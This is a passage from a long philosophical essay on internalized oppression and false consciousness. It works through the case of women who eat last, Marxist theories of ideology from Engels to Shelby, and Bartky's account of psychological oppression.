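# Internalized Oppression and False Consciousness: When May Sincerely Held Values Be Discounted?

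## Sincere endorsement and the reasons for doubting it

Internalized oppression occurs when members of an oppressed group adopt demeaning beliefs or norms about that group. False consciousness, an idea from the Marxist tradition, is a distorted understanding of one's own situation or interests that has social causes and helps to sustain domination. Philosophers, political theorists and psychologists use both terms to explain why people sometimes support arrangements that harm them. Those who apply either term to a person usually also suggest discounting her endorsement, which means giving it less weight than it would normally get. People have long disputed whether this is ever fair and who could be entitled to do it.

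Much of the recent philosophical argument concerns one case. A young woman grows up in a very conservative society, perhaps in South Asia, where wives commonly eat too little so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need, and she does the same. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, took the example from the philosopher Natalie Stoljar, who based it on reports by Serene Khader, a philosopher of international development. In the version in Pettigrew (2024), *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, the household has plenty of food, so nobody would go hungry if she ate properly. She values the sacrifice, prefers it and will defend it. Pettigrew adds that she came to prefer it because her society severely penalizes women who do otherwise.

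The case is stylised, but the practice is real. *When women eat last* (Hathi, Coffey and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2011 survey in which about a quarter of Indian households expected women to eat after the men had finished. *Determinants of intra-household food allocation between adults in South Asia* (Harris-Fry, Shrestha and colleagues, 2017) reviewed sixty works on how households share food. It found the most unequal sharing in households with severe or unexpected food shortages, and also in better-off, high-caste households, which are closest to Pettigrew's version. Most of this literature is old, and about half of it offers only theory, anecdote or speculation about causes.

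There is even less evidence that women endorse the practice rather than just follow it. Harris-Fry and colleagues summarise a 1987 village study by Khan and colleagues in western Uttar Pradesh, which relied on twenty main female informants. Respondents said that men should eat more because men earn and provide, and the researchers wrote that women "enjoy this spirit of sacrifice for the family". The belief was less common among women with their own income, held by three of six. Six women is a very small sample, and even if the difference is real, it has two possible explanations. These women may have kept the principle that earners should eat more and applied it to themselves. Or women may stop believing that they deserve less once they are in a position to claim more.

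A preference is a ranking of one thing above another. An endorsed value is something a person sincerely believes is good or right and stands by when asked. Someone can prefer tea to coffee without thinking that coffee drinkers do wrong, whereas the woman in the case thinks that a good wife eats last. A norm is a shared expectation about how people of a certain kind should behave, often with a penalty for those who don't. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) argues for distinguishing such concepts, because writers on development say "preferences" when they mean beliefs, choices, desires or values. It treats values as the most delicate of the four because a person's sense of meaning and self depends on them.

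### Why her word normally counts

Suppose a visitor tells this woman that she doesn't really believe what she says. The woman knows how her husband behaves when he is displeased, what her mother-in-law notices, which neighbours would take her side and what the sacrifice means to her. The visitor knows almost none of this and has to guess.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about Jayamma, an Indian woman who hauled bricks at a kiln for less pay than men got for lighter work, and who did not protest. To Nussbaum, Jayamma seemed to lack the sense that she was being wronged. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, calls this "highly speculative". Jayamma could see how other women in her position fared, and may instead have concluded that anger would be wasted effort.

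Better knowledge can't be the only reason, though, because people are often wrong about themselves and still have the right to decide. Another reason is that the life is hers to lead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), in its plainest definition, describes autonomy as governing oneself, moved by considerations and desires that do not simply come from outside. Autonomy has two parts, competence and authenticity. Competence includes rational thought and self-control. A value is authentic when it is the person's own, in some sense that philosophers dispute.

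Enoch thinks that a life goes better, other things being equal, for being autonomous, and asks anyone who doubts it to consider the alternatives: a person who stumbles into a career, or whom others force into her relationships, or who lives in the only place that was ever open to him. Such people may have good lives, but they are passengers in them. This also explains why consent has the power it has. An invitation turns a trespass into a dinner party. If a person's consent made no difference to what others might do with her body or her belongings, she would not be the author of those parts of her life. (Enoch distinguishes living by one's own deep commitments from having the last word, and both matter here.)

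Another consideration is respect, which people owe one another, in the Kantian tradition, because each can govern herself. That capacity has to be modest enough for most adults to have it; otherwise nearly everyone could be treated like a small child. The philosopher Uma Narayan sets a very low standard. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* quotes, she counts a choice as autonomous if the chooser is a normal adult, has no serious cognitive or emotional impairment, and is not being literally coerced. The woman in the case could well meet this standard. Narayan wants to limit what the state may do to people for their own good, and a low standard suits that purpose. Most feminist philosophers of autonomy set a higher one because they think oppression can damage self-government without causing such impairment or involving literal coercion.

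Respect in this sense requires more than leaving her alone. It also requires considering whether her reasons for eating last are good ones before treating them as symptoms.

### Why her word may not settle the matter

The force of consent depends on the conditions in which people give it. Enoch uses the example of a threatening robber to show that everyone accepts some limits on consent. Someone who hands over his wallet under threat, even enthusiastically, does not make the robber its owner. But this is an easy case, because the victim would take the wallet back once the threat was gone.

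Oppression, the systematic and unjust disadvantage of people as members of a social group, can shape the values of the people it disadvantages. A girl watches her mother eat last, hears the neighbours praise women who do, and sees what happens to those who don't. By the time she marries, she may think it right. Her agreement is then partly a product of the arrangement, so citing it as proof that the arrangement is fair is circular. Simone de Beauvoir described a woman who wants her enslavement so ardently that it seems to her to express her freedom. Martin (2024) uses this line as the epigraph to a paper on women's acquiescence, but interprets the acquiescence sympathetically, as an attempt to express autonomy in a society that leaves few ways of doing so.

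John Stuart Mill is the standard example of someone who examined consent too little. In 1859 he strongly denounced Mormon polygamy but ruled out forcible interference by the state because the women entered it voluntarily. Enoch calls this a "disturbing (and rare) failure" because Mill treated the women's consent as decisive without asking how their wills had been formed. Enoch doesn't claim that the state should have intervened, which he thinks is a very hard question. His criticism may be a little unfair, as he half concedes, because Mill did remark that custom teaches women to think marriage "the one thing needful", so that many would rather be one of several wives than not be a wife at all.

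Further reflection may not settle whether a woman's sincerely held value should be doubted, because oppression may have shaped her judgments about her values as much as the values themselves. For example, a woman who has learned to eat last may also have learned to be proud of being a woman who does.

People who doubt sincere endorsement tend to take the doubt too far. Everyone's values have causes, and everyone chooses from a restricted set of options. Pettigrew points out that if that alone made a choice less than one's own, there would be very little presumption against interfering with anybody. The argument from circularity shows that her agreement cannot justify the way her household shares food, but it does not show that the agreement isn't hers. One can think the norm thoroughly unjust and have no view about her psychology, and much of the confusion in this area comes from failing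 to separate these judgments.

### Four women who eat last

Seen from across the room, four quite different women could be doing the same thing.

One of them is making the best of bad options. She wants more food but takes less because asking for it would make things worse for her. Sedlander, Talegawkar and colleagues (2021), in *How gender norms affect anemia in select villages in rural Odisha, India*, ran focus groups with 124 people and heard of families in which a mother-in-law abandons her own meal if her son's wife touches the food. "I have to adjust," one woman said of living on leftovers. In such cases, Enoch advises asking which alternatives the person prefers her choice to. A woman may prefer being a man's third wife to staying unmarried among Mormons and still not prefer it to life in a more equal society. If so, the problem is her limited options rather than her preference, and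 Enoch says that taking away the best one while leaving the rest as they are would add insult to injury.

Khader uses the term "psychologizing the structural" for mistaking the best of a bad situation for what someone wants all things considered, according to a review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In a starker example from *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs*, a mother marries off her ten-year-old daughter because she cannot feed her and thinks a husband with money will keep the child alive. She knows the marriage is harmful and does not think it good. Telling her that she has absorbed patriarchal values means disbelieving her account of her own reasons.

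Another woman doesn't accept the norm but says she does because people are listening. Social scientists call this preference falsification, which means responding to social pressure by publicly stating a preference one does not hold. Unlike in the first situation, her words mislead as well as her conduct, so an interviewer who simply asks her will get the wrong answer. Silence can be a clue to what people privately believe. When Caldwell, Reddy and Caldwell studied villages in southern Karnataka in the early 1980s, people were reluctant to talk about who ate what, and the researchers took this as a sign that they believed in fair shares after all. But embarrassment is weak evidence of that belief. A large, separate body of evidence addresses how often people in subordinate positions feign agreement.

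A third woman has her facts wrong, perhaps believing that her body needs less food than it does. In the 1970s, Katona-Apte found that pregnant and breastfeeding women in two districts of Tamil Nadu avoided certain foods because of beliefs about the foods' properties, and ate less adequately as a result. Such a woman may value her health as much as any nutritionist does, but she needs information. Enoch's American example is a low-paid Walmart employee who votes on the belief that he lives in a land of unlimited opportunity, though nobody in his family has ever gone to college. This case overlaps with the others, because false beliefs have causes too. The fox in the fable decides that the grapes are sour after finding that he can't reach them, without learning anything new about the grapes. A woman who believes that she needs little food may likewise believe it because it makes her life bearable.

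The fourth woman knows how food affects her health, would not be punished for eating more, and sincerely believes that a wife should go without so that her husband can have plenty. She would teach her daughter the same. Removing penalties, guaranteeing her privacy or teaching her about iron deficiency would not change what she does. In the other cases, someone can help the woman by changing her options, safety or information while taking her values as they are. Only the fourth case raises the full problem, because the value itself is in question.

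It is hard to say how many such women there are. Baber thinks that authentic cases are rarer than the literature suggests, and that most of the women it describes are choosing the least bad option available. But Baber defines a preference as what a person would choose if she had all the relevant information, and so accepts that people can be mistaken about their own preferences. On this account, a fox who says he doesn't want the grapes is deceiving himself. Baber therefore defends poor women against the charge of having deformed desires partly by allowing that an observer may know their preferences better than they do. This is close to the presumption that made Nussbaum's remarks about Jayamma objectionable.

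People's answers in interviews are also hard to classify. In *Social and Cultural Barriers and Facilitators Affecting Mothers' Dietary Practices*, one woman in eastern Ethiopia said that wives serve their husbands first because the husband is the head of the household. Another said she did not want the community to know her as a woman who eats before her husband. The first sounds like the fourth woman and the second like someone avoiding gossip, but each could truthfully have said both things. In *Using a gender lens to understand eating behaviours of adolescent females*, married adolescents in Bangladesh said it was normal for them to get less food because they lived in their in-laws' home and earned nothing, but they may have meant either that this was right or only that it was usual.

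*Do changes in women's household status in Nepal improve access to food* goes further. It notes that earlier work described eating last as a way for new wives to show respect to elders and love to children, but concludes from its own interviews and survey data that the practice reflects power and low status and is not really a choice. The link with status seems solid enough, but it doesn't follow that eating last isn't a choice, because a practice can reflect a woman's low standing in the house and also be something she sincerely believes in. That combination makes the fourth woman a difficult case. She may have begun as the first, eating less to avoid trouble, and come to believe in the practice later, as Pettigrew's version of the story implies. Enoch calls the obstacles to knowing which description fits a given case almost insurmountable.

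Three bodies of thought offer reasons to doubt the fourth woman's endorsement, even if it is sincere. Marxists have argued that people living under unjust power understand their situation through ideas that help sustain that power. Feminist philosophers have asked how domination can work through a woman's sense of her own worth, and whether the preferences she forms under it are autonomous. Psychologists have tried to measure how far members of low-status groups apply society's poor opinion of their group to themselves and defend the system that ranks them low. All three groups have to explain what would make a sincerely held value not a person's own, and who could tell. A good answer to the first question would leave the second open, since someone might know precisely what an inauthentic value is and still be unable to recognise one in another person.

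## False consciousness and ideology in the Marxist tradition

Marxists have usually used false consciousness to explain why the underclass does not overthrow its rulers, even though it is always a majority. The reasoning, as Little sets it out in *False consciousness*, is that the underclass would quickly do so if social institutions did not hide from it how it is dominated and exploited. On this view, the fourth woman believes a wife should eat last because the belief keeps wives subordinate.

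Karl Marx, to whom most people attribute this account, never used the phrase "false consciousness". His collaborator Friedrich Engels did use it, but he was writing about intellectuals.

### What Marx and Engels wrote

In *The German Ideology*, drafted in 1845–46, Marx and Engels attacked the Young Hegelians, German philosophers who thought that people would become free by giving up false ideas about God and human nature. The usual account relies most heavily on one sentence from the manuscripts: "The thoughts of the dominant class are in every epoch the dominant thoughts." Marx and Engels add that this class also controls intellectual production, and that the thoughts of people who lack the means for it are subordinate.

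Roberts (2024), in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, takes this to be a claim about printing presses, libraries and universities, not about what goes on in workers' heads. The rulers decide what gets printed and taught, while everyone else faces censorship, illiteracy and a working day that leaves little time for reading. The rest of the manuscript supports him, because in it Marx and Engels mock the belief that ideas hold people captive. Marx writes that changed circumstances, not theoretical arguments, will remove such notions from people's minds. For the proletariat, he says, these notions "do not exist and hence do not require to be dissolved", and if workers ever had a religion, circumstances dissolved it long ago. This was a very optimistic view of European workers in the 1840s, and nobody who held it could also have thought that ruling-class doctrines kept those workers down. Still,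 Roberts may draw the distinction a little too sharply, since people who control what others read presumably have some effect on what they think.

The phrase "false consciousness" comes from *Engels to Franz Mehring*, a letter Engels wrote to the socialist historian in July 1893, ten years after Marx's death. In it, Engels admits that he and Marx had paid too little attention to how ideas come about. An ideologist, he writes, thinks consciously but "with a false consciousness", because "the real motives impelling him remain unknown to him". He supposes that his ideas come from pure thought, his own or his predecessors', and never looks for a cause outside it. Historians of economics, for example, treat Adam Smith's victory over the mercantilists as the discovery of something that had always been true, but Engels thinks it reflected changed economic facts. On their view, he jokes, Richard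 the Lionheart could have spared everyone five hundred years of misery by introducing free trade instead of going on crusade.

For Engels, the person with false consciousness is a thinker who is wrong about why he thinks as he does. Engels does not mention workers who are loyal to their masters. He also does not say that the thinker's conclusions are false. Smith could have been right about tariffs whatever moved him to write about them.

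McCarney (2005), in *Ideology and False Consciousness*, argues that Marx did not regard ideology as a kind of error. His best evidence is Marx's 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*, which calls law, politics, religion, art and philosophy the ideological forms in which people "become conscious of this conflict and fight it out". The conflict is between a society's productive forces and its economic relations, and people who become conscious of it are learning something. Marx also wrote of the proletarians' own ideological superstructure, apparently without meaning to criticise it. The main passage on the other side compares ideology to a camera obscura, which shows everything upside down. But McCarney points out that the German words usually translated as "in all ideology" more naturally mean "in the whole ideology", meaning the German one Marx was attacking.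 Marx was complaining that German idealists put ideas before material life, a complaint he could not have made about Adam Smith, whom he also counted as an ideologist.

McCarney is clearly right about the phrase and probably right about the word "ideology", but it doesn't follow that Marx thought workers saw their situation clearly. In *Capital* he described commodity fetishism, in which people see the price of a pair of shoes and lose sight of the labour and social relations that produced them. Little treats this as part of a single theory of how the underclass comes to be mistaken. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025) notes that Marx never called fetishism ideology. And because the illusion comes from buying and selling, it should affect employers as much as their workers, so it can't explain why the exploited in particular would accept their position.

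### From the ideologist to the worker

Lenin and other later Marxists built their theories without seeing *The German Ideology*, which stayed in an archive until 1923 and did not appear in full until 1932.

Lenin wrote *What Is to Be Done?* (1902) as strikes were spreading in Russia. Some socialists argued that workers should run their own movement and concentrate on pay, since a kopek added to the ruble was worth more than any politics. Lenin replied that "the only choice is: bourgeois or socialist ideology". He thought that workers could arrive by their own efforts only at trade-union consciousness, the conviction that they should combine, fight their employers and press for labour laws. Educated members of the propertied classes had worked out the theory of socialism, he argued, and someone had to bring it to the workers from outside. Cliff quotes his explanation that bourgeois ideas would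 otherwise win because they are older, more fully developed and have far more means of dissemination.

Lenin calls socialism an ideology, so for him the word can't imply error. The workers he describes are strikers who already resent their employers. He also says in a footnote that workers can help to create socialist theory if they acquire the knowledge of their age, and that they want to read whatever intellectuals read. Roberts finds the argument quite reasonable, since someone who works sixty hours a week for very little pay has many grievances and no time to design a different society. The trouble came from the claim that there were only two options. If every step away from socialism strengthened the enemy, there had to be one correct position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how "class consciousness" became shorthand for the correct party line and "false consciousness"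 for any deviation from it.

The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács turned this into a theory. In *History and Class Consciousness* (1923) he argued that what matters politically is a class's imputed consciousness, which is what its members would think if they fully grasped their situation and the interests arising from it. A survey could not discover this, since Roberts quotes him as saying that it is neither what individual proletarians think nor what the proletariat as a whole thinks. False consciousness is then the gap between what workers want and what they would want if they understood their situation and interests.

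Lukács needed a reason to believe that workers in particular could come to understand society as a whole. As Roberts reconstructs the argument, capitalism models every social relation on the commodity. Workers both make commodities and sell their own capacity to work as one, so they stand at the centre of the system and come to understand all of it by understanding themselves. This is unconvincing, because a man can assemble gearboxes for twenty years and have no idea how the firm that employs him raises money. The definition of imputed consciousness also means that no worker's sincere disagreement could count as evidence against the theory. If a worker studies the case for revolution carefully and rejects it, Lukács can reply that the worker has not yet grasped his situation.

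The Italian communist Antonio Gramsci took Lenin's ideas in another direction with his concept of hegemony, meaning rule that rests on leadership and consent as well as force. On Roberts's summary, a dominant class wins consent to the extent that it delivers fairly steady material gains, or convincingly appears to, and buys the support of other groups. Little stresses that Gramsci saw this as a contest, in which workers could use their own cultural institutions to influence how people understood society. Gramsci gives much less reason than Lukács to discount what a worker says, since someone who supports a government because his wages have risen every year may be making a bad bargain but isn't obviously confused.

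Herbert Marcuse belonged to the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists who took up Lukács's ideas after losing confidence in the working class. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he extended the criticism from people's beliefs to their wants. He defined false needs as those that particular social interests impose on individuals in order to repress them, and that perpetuate toil, aggressiveness, misery and injustice. He included most of the needs to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements suggest. A need could be false, in his view, even if satisfying it might make someone happy. He conceded that individuals must decide for themselves which of their needs are true, but only once they are free to answer, because the answer they give while others indoctrinate and manipulate them is not their own.

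Marcuse's definition conflates where a need comes from with whether it is bad for the person who has it. Toothpaste companies taught many people to brush their teeth for the sake of profit, and those people were better off. His concession also has little force, because he decides when people have become free enough to judge their own needs. Someone who says she has thought about it and likes her car can't rebut him, just as the worker couldn't rebut Lukács.

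### Does Lukács's model belong in Marxism?

Roberts does not want to abandon the idea of false consciousness completely, because anyone who organises oppressed people has to distinguish what they want now from what would free them, and has to ask them to risk their jobs and homes for their freedom. Strikers who call a man a scab are drawing the same distinction. Roberts objects that Lukács made freedom from domination the purpose of life, to which revolutionaries should sacrifice everything else. Roberts thinks this freedom matters because it lets people get on with their lives. Lukács also treated correct consciousness as a single thing that any true socialist would recognise, which left no room for honest disagreement about what to do. Roberts concludes that critics of ideology ended up believing, as the Young Hegelians had, that wrong ideas are what keep people unfree.

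Suther, in *Marxism as Idealism?*, defends Lukács against this charge. On his reading, class consciousness is what a worker would reach by following his own interests through, so it does not replace them with somebody else's. The worker wants a fair wage because he wants to run his own life. Wage labour promises him that freedom, but having to work for a wage contradicts it, so his own aim leads him beyond the wage system. Lukács did write that workers must overcome "inwardly" the conflict between their momentary interest and the ultimate goal. Suther also cites Marx's remark that "the educator must himself be educated" as evidence that Marx thought criticising ideas was part of changing society.

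Roberts, in *Three Varieties of Misunderstanding*, answers that Suther confuses two kinds of freedom. One is the capacity to act for reasons, which everyone has, including slaves and police officers. The other is political freedom, a social status that protects people from being dominated. Having the capacity doesn't commit anyone to putting political freedom above all other goals. Roberts says Suther's argument implies that a worker is irrational to try for a higher wage or to save for a down payment on a house. He adds that Marx took a fair day's wage to be capitalism's own standard of justice, which capitalism usually meets because employers pay the going value for workers' capacity to work, even as they use the workers up.

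Suther shows that Lukács can be read as less arrogant. A critic who starts from what a worker wants and argues that he can't get it this way is using ordinary persuasion, and the worker can argue back. But Suther also follows Hegel in holding that any rational person must be moved by freedom properly understood, which makes it hard for the worker to disagree. A man who is saving for a house may prefer a likely gain to an unlikely revolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that putting short-term interests first is not in itself irrational, since long-term plans are more uncertain. Roberts has the better case about the young Marx, but the theory could be true even if Marx would have mocked it.

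### Content, function and origin

In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), the philosopher Raymond Geuss wrote that a set of beliefs and attitudes may be false because of its content, its function or its origin. Suppose that a warehouse packer who can't afford to heat his flat believes that poor people, himself included, deserve to be poor.

A critic of the content says the packer is wrong to think that people are poor because they don't try hard enough. Suppose his town has a thousand jobs and twelve hundred people who want one. Two hundred will go without however hard they all try, although effort may affect which two hundred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this mistake of blaming individual choices for something that social conditions make more or less inevitable. It also describes beliefs that generate their own evidence. If police expect to find drugs on Black motorists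 and so stop more of them, they will make more arrests. They can then cite accurate arrest figures as proof that they were right, but the inference is bad.

Criticism of this kind is the easiest to defend, because anyone can check it. It also has the least to do with Marxism, since the packer is wrong about the number of jobs whether or not anyone oppresses him. Like the woman with mistaken ideas about nutrition, he needs information.

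Those who criticise the function of the packer's belief say that it helps to sustain an unjust order, because it leads him to stay out of the union and vote to cut benefits that he may need himself. But true beliefs can have the same effect. The belief that his boss will sack him if he strikes may keep him quiet for years and still be true. A belief's usefulness to employers is therefore no evidence that it is false.

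Marxists have often made a stronger claim, that workers hold such beliefs *because* the beliefs are useful to employers. Jon Elster and Michael Rosen are the best-known critics of this kind of explanation. The benefit to employers comes after the belief, so it can't by itself have caused it. The explanation lacks what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a feedback or selection mechanism, through which useful ideologies spread and useless ones die out. Biologists can say that animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, since natural selection explains how the pumping of earlier hearts led to later ones. In the packer's case, newspaper owners might hire columnists who blame the poor and drop those who blame employers. That would be a mechanism, and researchers could investigate it by checking who gets hired and whether packers read the columns.

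The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that people can have good evidence that something exists because of its effects before they know the mechanism, as naturalists did with the useful organs of animals before Darwin. Cohen is right in principle, but the naturalists had thousands of organs that closely fitted their uses, whereas defenders of the theory of ideology have often had little evidence except that oppressive societies last. Fear and the difficulty of organising would also explain that, and whether people at the bottom accept the ruling ideas at all is a separate empirical question.

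Criticizing a belief for its origin goes back to Engels's letter. The packer may believe that the poor deserve their poverty because this belief lets him look down on an unemployed neighbour, or because an unfair world would be harder to bear. One objection is that such criticism commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a belief because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, and benzene does have that structure. Marxists have a particular reason to avoid this fallacy. Lenin observed that Marx and Engels belonged to the bourgeois intelligentsia, so if bourgeois origins made a theory false, Marxism would be false too.

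The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more careful version. A belief is at fault if someone holds it only because of social facts that are no reason to hold it, and if becoming aware of those facts would undermine the belief. The packer might be embarrassed to learn his motive and think again. He might also say that he has other reasons, and it would then be hard to tell whether he had them all along or had just made them up. Even if the criticism succeeds, he may still be right, but his believing something is poor evidence for it because he would have believed it whatever the facts were. That is a good reason to discount his word on whether the arrangement is fair, but not yet a reason to override his choices.

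### Shelby's account and the problem of values

The philosopher Tommie Shelby has tried to combine what is sound in these criticisms. In his account, first set out in 2003, an ideology is a widely shared outlook whose cognitive defects help establish or reinforce oppression. His main example is racism. Slaveholders who talked constantly about liberty could think slavery acceptable because they accepted the false belief that Black people were naturally inferior. Shelby treats hidden motives as grounds for suspicion but not as proof that a belief is mistaken.

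This deals with several of the difficulties. The packer's accurate belief that he would lose his job for striking is not ideological, because there is nothing wrong with it, and neither is a harmless mistake about the age of the pyramids. Critics who say only that a belief has oppressive effects don't have to explain why it exists, so they avoid the worst of the objection about mechanisms, but they do have to show that the error causes those effects. Suppose the packer learned how few jobs there were. If he then stopped voting to cut benefits, the error had been sustaining his support for the cuts, but if he went on voting the same way, a critic would have to find another explanation for his vote.

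He might well go on believing that poverty is deserved, because this is only partly a belief about how the world is. It combines the factual claim that people become poor through idleness with the principle that idle people should bear the cost. Figures about vacancies bear only on the factual claim. Roberts gives the example of a subject who loves his king because he believes that God's will should be done, that human beings are weak and need a firm ruler, and that this royal family provides one. A critic could show him that the family governs badly, but no evidence about the family would bear on his belief that God's will should be done.

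Perhaps values can be false in the way that moral claims can. If so, a critic has to argue that the value is wrong, and calling it false consciousness adds nothing to the argument. People often arrive at bad moral views by themselves, and those views are still theirs. Roberts reports that Geuss instead asks what people would want if they had perfect knowledge and freedom. That gives "false" a meaning for values as well, but nobody has ever lived in those conditions, so the critic has to guess, though Geuss did want the people concerned to confirm the guess.

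The fourth woman is a hard case for Shelby as well. Her household treats her unjustly, and her belief that a wife should go without helps sustain that injustice. But she knows what the food would do for her, and she may also know that wives in other places eat with their husbands. On Shelby's account, her value is ideological only if she is mistaken about something. If she is, the mistake is most likely about her own worth compared with her husband's, but it is not obvious whether "he matters more than I do" is a false belief or another value.

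## Bartky on psychological oppression

Sandra Bartky, an American philosopher, argued that men dominate women partly through women's low opinion of themselves. If she was right, "he matters more than I do" may be a false belief with a traceable history, even when the woman who holds it calls it a value. Her main essays on the subject appear in *Femininity and Domination* (1990).

The American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois had described something similar in 1903, which he called double consciousness. Dular and Ward, in *The Harms of the Internalized Oppression Worry*, explain that Du Bois, a Black man in a society that denigrated Black people, saw himself both through other people's eyes and through his own. He still had his own view of himself, although it conflicted with theirs.

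Liebow (2016), in *Internalized Oppression and Its Varied Moral Harms*, traces Bartky's account to Frantz Fanon's work on psychic alienation, in which other people's contempt estranges someone from himself. Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique, wrote about colonized people in *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952). In the book's best-known scene, a white child points at him in fright, and Fanon begins to see his own body as the child sees it.

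### How people come to think less of themselves

In "On Psychological Oppression", first published in 1979, Bartky wrote that to be psychologically oppressed is "to be weighed down in your mind". People in this condition treat their own self-esteem harshly and so "become their own oppressors". An essay in Public Seminar, an online magazine, quotes her as saying that oppression need not involve physical deprivation, legal inequality or economic exploitation. A woman with a good salary and full legal rights can therefore be psychologically oppressed.

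Bartky describes three forms of psychological oppression, one of which is stereotyping. People call women childlike, more intuitive than rational, and happiest when they keep to their place, and Bartky noticed that racial minorities hear the same things. Someone who thinks a woman is childlike is unlikely to ask what she needs. The stereotype also affects her own plans, because if independence counts as masculine, a woman who wants to run her own life seems to be giving up her womanhood.

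Another is cultural domination. A girl who sees hardly any women in positions of power may conclude, without putting it into words, that women can't do such work. Police make the same bad inference from their arrest figures. In her case, excluding women produces the evidence that seems to justify excluding them.

Sexual objectification means treating someone as nothing more than a source of sexual pleasure. Suppose a woman is walking to work and thinking about a meeting when some men whistle at her. For the next hundred yards she thinks about how she looks from behind, seeing herself as she imagines the men see her.

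Each of these leads to what Bartky calls fragmentation. The woman on her way to work still knows that she is good at her job, but this other picture of herself conflicts with that knowledge. Bartky adds that the woman usually can't see where the division came from, and calls this mystification. The woman attributes the division to a flaw in her character, an inferiority complex or a neurosis.

She makes this mistake because she is in a double bind. Officially she is a free adult and anyone's equal, but in practice people discourage or prevent her from doing many of the things by which adults show that they are free. If she holds back, she seems to confirm that women are timid, and if she pushes forward, people find her unfeminine. Since nobody has openly forbidden her anything, she concludes that the fault is hers.

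Bartky says that psychologically oppressed people may come to believe that they lack the capacity for autonomy, whether or not they are in a position to exercise it. This belief can be false. Liebow describes a woman who manages a job, children, a house and elderly relatives, yet still thinks that her husband is the one to trust with important decisions. Seeing how much she manages would give an observer good reason to discount her opinion of herself.

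This kind of discounting is fairly harmless, because it means believing she is more competent than she says she is. It also gives nobody a reason to take decisions away from her. If she underrates her own judgment, other people should probably rely on it more.

### Seeing oneself as a wrongdoer

Bartky writes that her generalizations about women and autonomy hold of "White women, at least". Liebow argues that people of colour can internalize a different picture, in which they are dangerous rather than incapable. Her main example is the poet Ross Gay, who worries when he walks through a shop's alarm gate that something may have fallen into his pockets. When the police pull him over, he prays that there are no drugs in the car, although he doesn't use drugs. Gay once saw on the news that a man had mugged his elderly former neighbours, and he panicked at the thought that he had done it himself.

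Gay knows that he has done nothing wrong and suspects himself anyway, which is fragmentation in Bartky's sense. He is also in a double bind, since the officer who stops him says nothing about race and Gay can easily feel that he is being paranoid. Liebow points out that this sort of guilt is very hard to get rid of, because Gay hasn't hurt anyone he could apologize or make amends to.

Women who accept a demeaning idea of femininity can win respect by living up to it, whereas Gay couldn't win anyone's respect by living up to the stereotype and shoplifting. A woman who defers to her husband and puts others first can be a "good woman", and other people will praise her for it. She sees herself as less capable than a man but as a decent member of the moral community.

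Liebow adds that women of colour face both stereotypes and sometimes use one against the other. When the FBI put the activist Angela Davis on its most wanted list, she disguised herself with a straight-haired wig, false eyelashes and more make-up than she had ever imagined wearing in public. She thought nobody would take a glamorous woman for a revolutionary. Liebow sees this as a public version of what many women do when they feel like criminals and fall back on internalized ideas of femininity. But Davis chose the disguise to hide from the police, so it is very weak evidence of what she had internalized.

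Another of Liebow's examples is more troubling. She quotes a report of Latina and Latino students who complain that undocumented immigrants take jobs and live off welfare, and she treats this as internalized prejudice. Some of them also believe that undocumented students get more financial aid than citizens do. That mistake could be corrected, since undocumented students can't get federal aid. The rest may be prejudice, or it may be an opinion about immigration that these students would defend. Unlike Gay, who would be delighted to lose his suspicion of himself, the students think they are right.

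### A feminist ashamed of her desires

In *Feminine Masochism and the Politics of Personal Transformation*, Bartky turns from beliefs to desires. She describes P., a feminist activist who has fantasies of submission and humiliation and is deeply ashamed of them. P. would be mortified if other people found out. She also thinks less of herself because she keeps imagining the kind of brutality she has committed herself to ending. P. could try to give up either the shame or the desire, and Bartky considers each in turn.

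Members of Samois, a group of lesbian feminists who defended sadomasochism, would tell P. to give up the shame. They argued that the partners consent and control what happens, that nobody suffers real harm, and that sexual satisfaction is good in itself. Bartky agrees that feminists should defend sexual minorities against conservatives. But she thinks consent doesn't settle the main question, because a society can shape what women want without using force or fraud or violating anyone's rights. In her view, women's acceptance of male dominance must have something to do with many women finding it exciting.

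Bartky admits that she can't say how this works. She writes that it would be absurd to claim that women accept 62 cents for every dollar a man earns because low pay excites them, but she finds it just as naive to deny any connection. That is weak support for a large claim, and many people must both have fantasies of submission and bargain hard at work.

Bartky's argument about P. herself is better. People want the parts of their lives to fit together, and Bartky complains that liberals overlook that someone may find her own sexuality "arbitrary, hateful, and alien to the rest of her personality". P.'s shame is painful, but it reflects a real conflict between what she wants and what she believes.

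P. might therefore try to change what she wants. Bartky imagines her seeing a therapist and then a feminist therapist, neither of whom helps. Some radical feminists would tell P. that any woman with the right political analysis and enough willpower can alter her desires. Bartky calls this view sexual voluntarism and thinks it both false and cruel. If rewards and punishments determined desire, she argues, people would not have gone on being gay through so much persecution. Voluntarists also make victims responsible for their own condition. Oppression can damage people in ways that nobody can repair, and P. may have to live with some of that damage. Bartky has no practical advice for her and ends by leaving readers to decide whether she has only written a new excuse for a very old hypocrisy.

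Bartky doesn't quite explain why P.'s principles belong to her and her desires do not. She cites psychoanalytic work suggesting that a person's sexual desires may be central to her identity, and P.'s fantasies go back much further than her politics. The best answer is that P. stands by her principles and not by her fantasies. But then Bartky is relying on P.'s endorsement, and discounts the desires because P. has already disowned them.

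The members of Samois had not disowned their desires. They also called themselves feminists, so Bartky could argue that they had misunderstood what feminism requires. She may have been right, but this is an ordinary political disagreement, and she could make the argument without a theory about what they had internalized.

### Discipline that nobody in particular imposes

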